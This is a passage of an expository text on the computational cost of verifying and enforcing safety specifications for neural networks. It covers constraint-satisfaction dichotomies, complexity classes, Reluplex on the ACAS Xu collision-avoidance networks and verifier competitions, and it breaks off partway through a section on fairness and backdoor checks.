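# Expressive safety specifications and the cost of verifying or enforcing them

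## Specifications, constraint languages and the cost of checking them

A safety specification states precisely what a system's behaviour must satisfy. For example, it might require that an aircraft controller never advises a turn towards another aircraft, or that a loan model gives the same answer to two applicants who differ only in gender. Engineers write specifications in formal languages so that a computer can check whether a system meets them or enforce them. Checking tends to require more computation as the language becomes more expressive, and for some languages no algorithm can do it. Logicians and computer scientists worked out much of this trade-off for formulas and ordinary programs, and their results are now relevant to neural networks and the software agents built from them.

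### Specifications, verifiers and enforcers

A specification language is the set of relations and connectives from which specifications may be built. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a compact one. Its basic statements are linear inequalities between real numbers, such as 2x + y ≤ 5, and claims of the form "network N turns input x into output y". Its connectives are "not", "or" and "there exists", and from these "and", "if … then" and "for all" follow. That is already enough to write down robustness, the demand that small changes to an image should not change its label:

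for all x in R and all x′ with |x₁ − x′₁| + … + |xₘ − x′ₘ| ≤ ε, the network puts x and x′ in the same class.

Here R is a chosen set of images, the xᵢ are pixel values and ε is the total change allowed. A fairness specification has much the same form, but compares all pairs of applicants who agree on every feature except the sensitive ones.

Nobody knows how to write some requirements as formulas. An animal classifier is correct if it labels dogs as dogs, but nobody can state mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. A faster computer does not help, because a requirement has to be specified before it can be checked.

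Verification means establishing, before a system is used, that it meets a specification on every input the specification covers. Enforcement means making the system's behaviour meet the specification, either through the way engineers build the system or through a component that corrects or blocks its outputs and actions. A verifier has to cover all the inputs at once, and there may be infinitely many, whereas a blocking component only has to check each output as it arrives, usually within milliseconds.

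A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that breaks the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that certifies nothing is sound. A verifier is complete if it reaches a correct verdict on every instance, given enough time. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, and a toy network shows why. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, let two hidden units both compute max(0, x), and let the output be the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. A verifier that records only the range of each unit finds that both lie between 0 and 1, so it can only bound their difference between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot confirm that the output is at most 0.5, and returns "unknown". To confirm this, it would have to track the dependency between the two units, and tracking such dependencies is what makes verifying a large network slow.

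An enforcer is sound if it never lets a violation through, and transparent if it never blocks or alters compliant behaviour. A filter that blocks everything is sound but useless, so the number of violations an enforcer stops means little without the number of harmless actions it also stops.

### Safety and liveness

Many specifications concern a run over time rather than a single input and output. A safety property, in the technical sense, is one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be undone. "The robot arm never enters the marked zone" is a safety property because once the arm has entered the zone, nothing it does later repairs the run. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "every request eventually gets a reply". However long a request has waited, the reply may still come, so no finite record of a run can prove a violation.

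In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined liveness and showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Small changes of wording can change which kind of property a requirement is. "Every request eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, but "every request gets a reply within ten steps" is a safety property, because ten steps without a reply are enough to show a violation.

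The distinction between safety and liveness determines what a monitor can enforce. Fred Schneider later modelled monitors that respond to a potential violation by halting the program, and Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) recount his finding that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. Halting keeps the arm out of the zone, but it cannot make a reply arrive. Monitors that may also delay, suppress or insert actions can enforce more properties. In everyday use, "safety" covers both kinds of property, so people would call an alarm that must eventually sound a safety feature, even though the requirement is formally a liveness property.

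### Schaefer's theorem

Constraint satisfaction gives the cleanest account of how the expressiveness of a specification language determines the computation needed to check it. Suppose every variable is either yes or no. A constraint language, as complexity theorists call this sort of specification language, is a set of relations, each of which is a list of permitted combinations of values. For example, "if A then B" permits every combination except A yes with B no. An instance applies relations from the language to variables, using each relation any number of times, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of yes and no satisfies all the constraints. To verify a system, we write the system and the negation of its specification as constraints. A satisfying assignment is then a violation, and if there is none, the specification holds.

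Given the rules "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", fixing A at yes and propagating the consequences makes B, then C, then D yes. If another constraint fixes D at no, no assignment satisfies all the constraints. Otherwise, every variable that hasn't been forced can be no. A rule fails only when its "if" part is yes and its "then" part is no, and propagation has already made the "then" part yes wherever the "if" part is yes. Each variable changes at most once, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules.

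Suppose we add one more relation, "exactly one of these three". If A is yes, B and C must be no, and propagation still works. If A is no, either B or C is yes, but the rule doesn't determine which. A solver has to try one, follow the consequences and perhaps go back to try the other. With many overlapping triples, the number of combinations of guesses can double with every triple added. The problem is now NP-complete, which roughly means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

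In 1978 Thomas Schaefer proved that, for every finite constraint language over yes/no variables, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size) or NP-complete. It is solvable in polynomial time if all the language's relations belong to the same one of six classes. Chen (2006), in *A Rendezvous of Logic, Complexity, and Algebra*, presents a later form of the theorem that ties each class to an operation, which must turn permitted combinations into permitted combinations. The table applies each operation to "exactly one of three", whose permitted combinations are 100, 010 and 001, with 1 for yes.

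| Class in plain words | Operation | Result for "exactly one of three" |
|---|---|---|
| Every constraint holds when all variables are no | Set everything to no | 000 |
| Every constraint holds when all variables are yes | Set everything to yes | 111 |
| "If A and B and … then C", and bans such as "not all of A, B, C" | AND of two combinations | 100 and 010 give 000 |
| "If A then B or C or …", and demands such as "at least one of A, B, C" | OR of two combinations | 100 and 010 give 110 |
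| Conditions on at most two variables at a time | Majority vote of three combinations | 000 |
| Parity: "an even (or odd) number of these are yes" | Exclusive OR of three combinations | 111 |

None of the six results is a permitted combination, so the relation fails every test and gives an NP-complete problem even on its own. The rule "if A then B" passes every test except the last.

These operations matter because they let the solver find a solution without guessing. If AND preserves every relation in the language, the solver can run propagation, then set each variable to no where no is still possible and to yes otherwise. For each constraint, this assignment is the AND of all the combinations that remain after propagation, so the constraint permits it. Chen gives an algorithm of this sort for AND and OR, a version for majority that propagates over groups of up to three variables, and the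 standard elimination method for linear equations for parity.

The difficulty of checking depends on the language as a whole. If the only relation is "at least one of these three", answering yes to everything satisfies every instance, and if the only relation is "not all three of these", answering no to everything does. A language that contains both is NP-complete, as one of Chen's exercises asks the reader to show. Two teams could therefore make a shared policy language hard by each adding a type of rule that is harmless on its own. Leaving a relation out may not help, since the remaining relations can sometimes express it using extra variables. A designer can mechanically test a proposed list of yes/no relations against the six operations before anyone writes a rule.

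Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured that the same split holds when variables take any finite number of values. Bulatov (2017), in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs*, and Zhuk (2017), in *A Proof of CSP Dichotomy Conjecture*, proved it independently. A single condition replaces the six operations. The problem is solvable in polynomial time if there is an operation w that preserves the language and for which the position of one odd value makes no difference:

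w(y, x, …, x) = w(x, y, x, …, x) = … = w(x, …, x, y).

Otherwise the problem is NP-complete. Earlier work had already proved the NP-completeness half, and Bulatov and Zhuk each gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the remaining cases. Such a clean split is unusual. Richard Ladner had shown in the 1970s that, unless P equals NP, some problems in NP are neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-complete.

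Networks mostly compute with real numbers, of which there are infinitely many, so the finite theorem does not apply to them directly. It is a model of where cost comes from. Bollig shows the counterpart in a ReLU network, whose units output max(0, z). One unit with weighted input z and output y becomes the constraint

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

Linear programming solves linear inequalities joined only by "and" in polynomial time. Each ReLU unit in a network adds an "or" because it can be either on or off, so a network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, called activation patterns. These choices come from the network, even though the specification may be a single inequality, which is why checking simple input-output limits on a ReLU network is already NP-complete.

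### A ladder of complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The questions in the last column are examples.

| Class | What belongs to it | A question about a network |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm solves in polynomial time | Does the network label this one image "dog"? |
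| NP | "Yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly | Does some input in this range push the output above 5? |
| co-NP | "No" answers have such certificates | Does the output stay at or below 5 on every input in this range? |
| Polynomial hierarchy | Questions with a fixed number of switches between "there exists" and "for all"; Σ₂ᴾ is the "exists, for all" class | Is there one sticker that fools the network on all images in this set? |
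| #P | Counting the certificates of an NP problem | On how many of the possible yes/no inputs does the network answer yes? |
| ∃R | Whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers | Does a network whose units square their input output exactly 0 anywhere? |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can a network of yes/no units that feeds its output back as input ever reach its alarm state? |
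| NEXPTIME | Like NP, but certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check | Does some text of at most a billion words make this language model answer "yes"? |
| Undecidable | No algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance | Will a feedback network with exact fractions and no time limit ever output "stop"? |

NP and co-NP are the classes that come up most often in verification. A single bad input proves that a network breaks its specification, and anyone can check it by running the network once. There may be no comparably short proof that no bad input exists. In the NEXPTIME row, the limit takes ten digits to write, but the text that serves as the certificate can run to a billion words. Problems in this class typically have certificates much longer than the question.

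Apart from #P and ∃R, each rung of the ladder contains those below it: P lies inside both NP and co-NP, the polynomial hierarchy contains all three, PSPACE contains the hierarchy, and NEXPTIME contains PSPACE. #P does not fit on the ladder because its answers are numbers rather than yes or no. Seinosuke Toda proved that a machine that could get exact counts in a single step could solve everything in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. Counting can also be hard where deciding is easy. For the "if A then B" rules that propagation handles well, counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete. Of Schaefer's six classes, counting is easy only for parity constraints. ∃R contains NP and lies within PSPACE, but its position relative to the levels of the hierarchy has not been established.

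Formulas with many quantifiers can still be decided efficiently if the conditions under the quantifiers are restricted. Deciding Boolean formulas with any number of alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers is PSPACE-complete in general, but Chen points out that the problem is in P if the conditions all have the form "if A and B then C", or all involve at most two variables. For requirements about time, *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* similarly classifies fragments of a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually" as tractable, NP-hard or PSPACE-hard, depending on which temporal and logical operators a formula may combine.

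### Halting and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this from halting to program behaviour in general. If a property depends on what a program computes rather than on how its text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem concerns all programs in a general-purpose language, which matters when writers use it to argue that nobody can verify alignment.

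It does not apply, for example, to feed-forward ReLU networks, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers and always finish. Bollig proves that, for these networks, an algorithm can decide whether any sentence of the specification language described above holds, including sentences that express robustness and fairness.

### What a worst-case result implies

These classifications describe the hardest instances in a family of problems. If a verification problem is NP-complete, then, unless P equals NP, every algorithm that is correct on all instances takes more than polynomial time on some of them. The result does not establish which instances those are, how often they occur, or whether a particular network is among them. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, yet SAT solvers routinely settle industrial problems with millions of variables.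 They succeed because formulas from real designs have structure, and a single deduction can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

Undecidability likewise rules out only a single method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it will stop. Particular cases can be easy, such as a loop that counts to ten. Engineers can still use a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", restrict systems to a class that an algorithm can handle, or build a system together with a proof that it meets its specification.

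Positive theoretical results need the same care. A method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of weights is polynomial, but it would take 10²⁷ steps on a network with a billion weights. Decidability is a weaker guarantee, since it means only that some algorithm always finishes with an answer. Bollig's proof gives such an algorithm, but he does not aim for efficient methods, and he notes that practical networks can have millions of parameters. Average difficulty can also mislead, because a verifier that handles nearly all the networks engineers train may still time out on one that an adversary designed to exhaust it.

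## Input-output limits on a collision-avoidance network

A rule such as "if the inputs are in this range, the outputs are in that range" is about the minimum anyone would want to specify for a neural network. In 2017 a group at Stanford proved such rules for a set of networks that steer a drone away from other aircraft. Developers of verifiers still test their tools on these networks.

### What the networks decide

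ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new airborne collision-avoidance system, advises a drone whether to turn and how sharply. Its developers first used a lookup table that mapped sensor readings to advice, but the table took more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small neural networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes.

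The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which it lies, its heading ψ relative to the drone's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advice. The developers fixed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network therefore has five inputs. It has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

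Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulations can't cover all of a network's infinitely many possible inputs, so the network may still give a wrong answer for an input that falls between two that engineers tested.

### One property written out

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and coming towards the drone, and covers all inputs with

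1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so a ψ close to π means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. At these speeds they would cover the distance between them in less than a second. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. A violation is an input in this range whose scores satisfy

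y_clear ≤ y_weak left, y_clear ≤ y_weak right, y_clear ≤ y_strong left, y_clear ≤ y_strong right.

All nine conditions are linear and must hold together, so if the network were also linear, a single linear program would determine whether they can all be met. Other properties need several such queries. Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder approaches closely from the left. It fails if any of the other four scores is lower, so the verifier can run one query for each.

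### What Reluplex found

Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify networks with perhaps 20 hidden units. General-purpose solvers treat each ReLU as either on or off, and in the worst case must check 2³⁰⁰ combinations for a single ACAS Xu network. Reluplex postpones these choices by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and allows their values to temporarily violate the ReLU function.

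Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises the network's output to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5, which no longer matches that unit's input of 0. It then raises the input to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. All the constraints now hold, and the algorithm reached this solution without fixing either unit as on or off.

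It makes such a choice only after it has repaired the same unit five times. It also narrows the range of each variable as it runs, and once a unit's incoming value can no longer change sign, that unit needs no choice. Choosing for about a tenth of the units often determined all the others.

In a trial on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none, the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, and Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The ten properties took Reluplex much longer. The table gives the total time for each property over the networks on which Reluplex reached a verdict.

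| Property | Networks | Verdict | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Holds on all | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear" | 42 | Holds on all | 3.5 |
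| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

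That makes 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network. Property 7, which the tool could not settle, covers nearly the whole input space, so few units have a fixed state at the start. The size of the input region also mattered in another experiment. Around one chosen input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 could not alter the advice, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

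The 35 failures of property 2 were harmless and came from a mistake in the specification. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advice, so after a turn they may score "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away, which Katz and colleagues report was acceptable. The failure of property 8 was a real error in the network, whose output differed from the lookup table, and the remedy was to retrain it.

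Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. Katz and colleagues left for later work whether a drone that follows the advice from second to second avoids a collision. They used floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitored the rounding error, but acknowledged that monitoring it did not make the results strictly sound.

### Why finding a violation is NP-complete

*Reluplex* included a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input and output satisfying given linear constraints. When those constraints describe a violation, proving that none exists is therefore co-NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

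The original proof that the problem is in NP used the violating input as the certificate. But it did not show why the input should be short, and a number with exponentially many digits would take too long to read. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which for an ACAS Xu network is a list of 300 bits. Once the pattern fixes every unit as on or off, the constraints no longer contain an "or", and the whole problem is a linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with reasonably few digits, so a violating input can also serve as a short enough certificate.

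To show that the problem is NP-hard, we translate a known hard problem into it. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the values r₁, r₂ and r₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃).

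| r₁, r₂, r₃ | 1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃ | After ReLU | Clause output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½ | −½ | 0 | 1 |

The ReLU keeps a clause with three true parts from counting more than a clause with one. The network adds up the clause outputs, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal the number of clauses.

The last row of the table shows a loophole. Since 1 − ½ is also ½, setting every input to ½ satisfies every clause of every formula. The construction has to force the inputs to 0 or 1, and linear constraints joined by "and" cannot do that, because any range that contains 0 and 1 also contains ½. Sälzer and Lange therefore add a second small piece of network for each input:

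ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

This gives ½ + 0 − ½ = 0 at x = 0 and 0 + ½ − ½ = 0 at x = 1, but −½ at x = ½ and −0.3 at x = 0.3. The specification requires the result to be zero, which happens only when x is 0 or 1. The original proof used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and required a result between 0 and ε. This still allowed values other than 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, x = ½ gives 0 and passes. Katz and colleagues also corrected this piece in a later version of their article.

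One hidden layer is enough for hardness. Sälzer and Lange limit the inputs to between 0 and 1 and let the network compute

(sum over variables of ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)).

Each variable adds at most ½ to the output, and exactly ½ only when it is 0 or 1. Each broken clause subtracts from the output. With n variables, the output can therefore reach n/2 only if the inputs are a satisfying assignment. Their example, (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D), needs 11 ReLU units and an output of 2. Setting B and C to 1 and the others to 0 gives 2 − 0 = 2. Setting everything to 0 breaks the first clause and gives 2 − 1 = 1, and setting everything to ½ gives 0. The specification is just a range for each input and one equation on one output, so simplifying it further could not make the problem easy.

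### Restrictions that make the problem easier

If every unit uses the identity function instead of ReLU, the network is linear and the question can be decided with one linear program. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can also be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded, however many identity units there are. With at most ten ReLUs, for instance, there are at most 1,024 activation patterns to try.

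Limiting the number of inputs also helps, at least for some networks. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. With 300 ReLUs, these lines cut the plane into at most 45,151 regions, so at most that many of the 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns can occur. Within each region, the network is linear. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm that lists the regions and solves linear programs in each. For a fixed number of inputs, its running time is polynomial in the number of units.

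The time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though. With five inputs, 300 units can produce about 20 billion regions, and an image classifier may have thousands of inputs. The paper proves a similar bound for "two-level lattice" networks, which select from a list of linear functions by taking minima and maxima. Such a network may need exponentially more units than an ordinary deep network to compute the same function, so converting a network to this form may save no time overall.

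### Why random noise in the weights does not help

The networks in the 3SAT construction have very particular weights. Hard cases might depend on exact coincidences between weights, which training would rarely produce and a little random noise would destroy. Something similar is true of the simplex method, which takes exponential time on specially built problems. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that its expected time becomes polynomial after small random changes to the numbers in the problem.

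*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves the claim in its title. The proof starts from the fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish 3SAT formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian encodes a formula with m clauses as a network with one hidden layer whose maximum output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates.

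For 600 clauses, the greatest output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if every assignment breaks a tenth of the clauses. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 190, which leaves a margin of 10 on either side. If each of the roughly 8,400 weights and biases receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), the largest change in the output over all inputs averages at most about 5.4. The noise therefore almost never changes the answer. Longer formulas have more weights, but the margin grows in the same proportion.

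If a complete verifier were fast on average over the noise for every original network, every problem in NP would thus have a fast randomised algorithm, which hardly anyone expects. Soltanalian claims only that noise alone cannot guarantee that trained networks are easy to verify, not that they are usually hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the noise is added before verification starts, so the verifier still searches only over inputs. Checking every possible small change to the weights is a different problem, which arises with hardware faults.

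### How branch-and-bound verifiers work

Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound. They compute a cheap bound on the output, and if it is too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into cases and bound each one. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), for x between −1 and 1,

and the claim that f never exceeds 0.6. It is true, since the maximum is 0.5, at x = ½.

The method that needs the least computation tracks only the range of values each unit can take. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and ½, so f is at most 1. This bound is not enough to prove or disprove the claim.

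A better method bounds each unit by straight lines. On this range ReLU(x) lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − ½) lies on or above the line λ(x − ½) for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The slope λ = ¼ gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ½(x − ½) = 0.75.

No other slope does better, so the claim is still open.

The verifier now branches on the first unit. If x ≤ 0, both units are off and f is 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x, and the slope λ = ½ for the second unit gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − ½) = 0.5. Both cases satisfy the claim, so the verifier doesn't need to split on the second unit.

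Splitting on every unit would leave only linear programs, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every unit, and verifiers are fast only when their bounds are tight enough to close most branches early. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, one of the leading tools, does this. α,β-CROWN carries the straight-line bounds back from the output to the input and adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent. It also builds the constraints from earlier splits into the bounds, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for each case, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a technique from SAT solvers to record combinations of unit states that led to a dead end, so that it never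 explores them again.

### Results from the verification competition

Developers have compared their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA, third. A correct verdict earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. The next competition was due to take place in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

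ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller benchmarks. The organisers apply properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. They allow 116 seconds for each task, though some took days in 2017.

It is harder to say how large a network verifiers can handle. The largest in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved its tasks. Some of those tasks also vary only one pixel, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check than varying the whole image. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) puts the state of the art for robustness at somewhat over a million neurons and describes anything beyond a few million as a challenge. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for an image classifier with 19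 convolutional layers, from a benchmark whose networks have up to 3.8 million parameters, compared with billions in large language models. They split the weights between two graphics processors because memory can run out before time does.

Size is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the difficulty depends on both the function the network computes and how the network represents it. ReluSplitter, one benchmark in the competition, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units whose state is uncertain, which makes the same property harder to verify.

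Verifiers can have bugs, and some benchmarks are designed to catch them. One contains hidden violations that ordinary search methods struggle to find, so any tool that reports a proof there is almost certainly wrong. Another converts 100 random 3SAT formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much as the hardness proof does. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round. Manino and colleagues warn that the differences due to rounding are large enough to invalidate many such proofs.

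### VNN-LIB and Vehicle

Until a few years ago, every verifier had its own format for properties. The competition uses a common language, VNN-LIB, which is narrow enough for many tools to support. A VNN-LIB file names a network's input and output variables and describes a violation using linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The property fails if the solver finds values that fit the description, and holds if the solver proves that none exist.

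The version of VNN-LIB used in the competition could not directly express some requirements. In one benchmark, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, the permitted output range depends on the input, so the network was changed to also output its inputs. In another, about power grids, the requirement involves sines and cosines, so those functions were built into the network. Both workarounds keep the specification language simple, but the verifier still has to handle the added functions.

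Each competition task also involves only one network. To check that no two similar inputs anywhere in the input space get very different scores, a verifier has to compare two runs of the same network. Katz and colleagues did this by placing two copies side by side, which doubled the number of ReLUs, and they could prove the property only for small networks. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025.

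Daggitt also helped develop Vehicle, a richer language that a compiler translates into solver queries. The ACAS Xu networks take scaled inputs, so in a query for property 3 the distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes a narrow range near −0.3, which is hard for a person to check. In Vehicle, an engineer can define "directly ahead" and "moving towards" in feet and radians, then state that for all inputs, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The compiler expands the definitions, rescales the numbers, negates the statement and splits it into queries for a solver such as Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. This makes specifications easier to write and read, but each query can still only test whether a violating input exists, which rules out questions such as whether a single sticker fools the network on every image.

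## Fairness, backdoor and hardware-fault checks

Checking many requirements takes more than a search for one bad input. A fairness rule compares two applicants, a backdoor scan checks whether one sticker triggers the backdoor on every image, and a check for memory faults has to consider changes to the network's weights. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Adrian Wurm states a range of such requirements as exact questions about ReLU networks and works out how hard they are to answer. The difficulty depends mostly on how often the specification switches between "there exists" and "for all", and on whether it ranges over inputs or weights.

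### Sontag's theorem

The constraints that describe a ReLU network's units form one formula of linear inequalities, whose length is proportional to the network's size. The weights are fixed numbers, so the formula never multiplies two variables together. Adding quantifiers to such formulas gives the logic called real addition. Bollig's algorithm decides whether a sentence in this logic is true by translating it into automata that read the digits of real numbers, but this translation does not give a useful bound on the computation required.

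Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, showed that restricting each quantifier to a suitable finite set of fractions doesn't change whether a sentence is true. Their procedure can still need memory exponential in the sentence's length. Eduardo Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that deciding sentences with a fixed number k of alternating quantifier blocks is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. For one block, the class is NP or co-NP. For two blocks, it is Σ₂ᴾ if the sentence starts with "there exists" and the complementary class, Π₂ᴾ, if it starts with "for all".

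A block can hold any number of variables, so "for all x and for all x′" is one block. The values of the hidden units don't add a block either, because the input determines them. Counting a property's blocks therefore gives an upper bound on its complexity. Hardness needs a separate proof for each property, because the sentences that describe networks might be easier to decide than sentences of real addition in general. In the table, "complete" means that hardness has been proved, and "at most" means that only the upper bound is known.

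| Question about a ReLU network | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output ignore the secret inputs? | for all | co-NP-complete |
| Does raising one input never lower the output? | for all | co-NP-complete |
| Does changing a protected attribute never change the class? | for all | co-NP-complete |
| Do all inputs with outputs in a given range lie close together? | for all | co-NP-complete |
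| Does some patch force one class on all images, with pixel values from a finite list? | exists, for all | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| The same, with any real pixel values? | exists, for all | at most Σ₂ᴾ |
| Does every input have a small change that alters its class? | for all, exists | at most Π₂ᴾ |
| Do two groups receive nearly the same set of outputs? | for all, exists | at most Π₂ᴾ |
| Can a thief remove a watermark without changing normal behaviour, using weights of limited length? | exists, for all | at most Σ₂ᴾ |
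| Can changing a few weights, to values from a finite list, repair the network? | exists, for all | at most Σ₂ᴾ |
| Can small weight changes and some input together cause a violation? | exists | ∃R-complete |
| Does the network stay safe under all small weight changes? | for all | ∀R-complete |

∀R contains the problems whose negations are in ∃R. The last two rows have only one block of quantifiers, but Sontag's theorem does not cover them because the unknown weights multiply other unknowns.

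### Comparing two runs of a network

Non-interference comes from computer security, where it means that secret data must not affect what an observer sees. For a network, it requires N(x) = N(x′) for all inputs x and x′ that agree on the public features. Monotonicity requires that raising a given input never lowers the output. Regulators impose it on credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's predicted class stay the same when a protected attribute changes. The original definition, by Matt Kusner and colleagues, uses a causal model to work out which other features would change. Wurm's version only applies a fixed linear change to the protected input, such as replacing t with 1 − t.

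All three properties compare two runs of the same network, so a verifier can again work on two copies of it. For non-interference, the copies receive the same public features p but different secret features, s and s′. The verifier searches for an input on which N(p, s) and N(p, s′) differ. Any such input is quick to confirm, so the problem is in co-NP. Existing verifiers can handle it, but someone must first write the software that builds the doubled network.

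The hardness proofs start from a network g that encodes a 3SAT formula, much as in the proof for input-output limits. Its output is 0 everywhere if no assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise ranges from 0 up to 1. If all inputs are secret, non-interference requires g to be constant, which it is only if the formula is unsatisfiable. For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and lets the network compute

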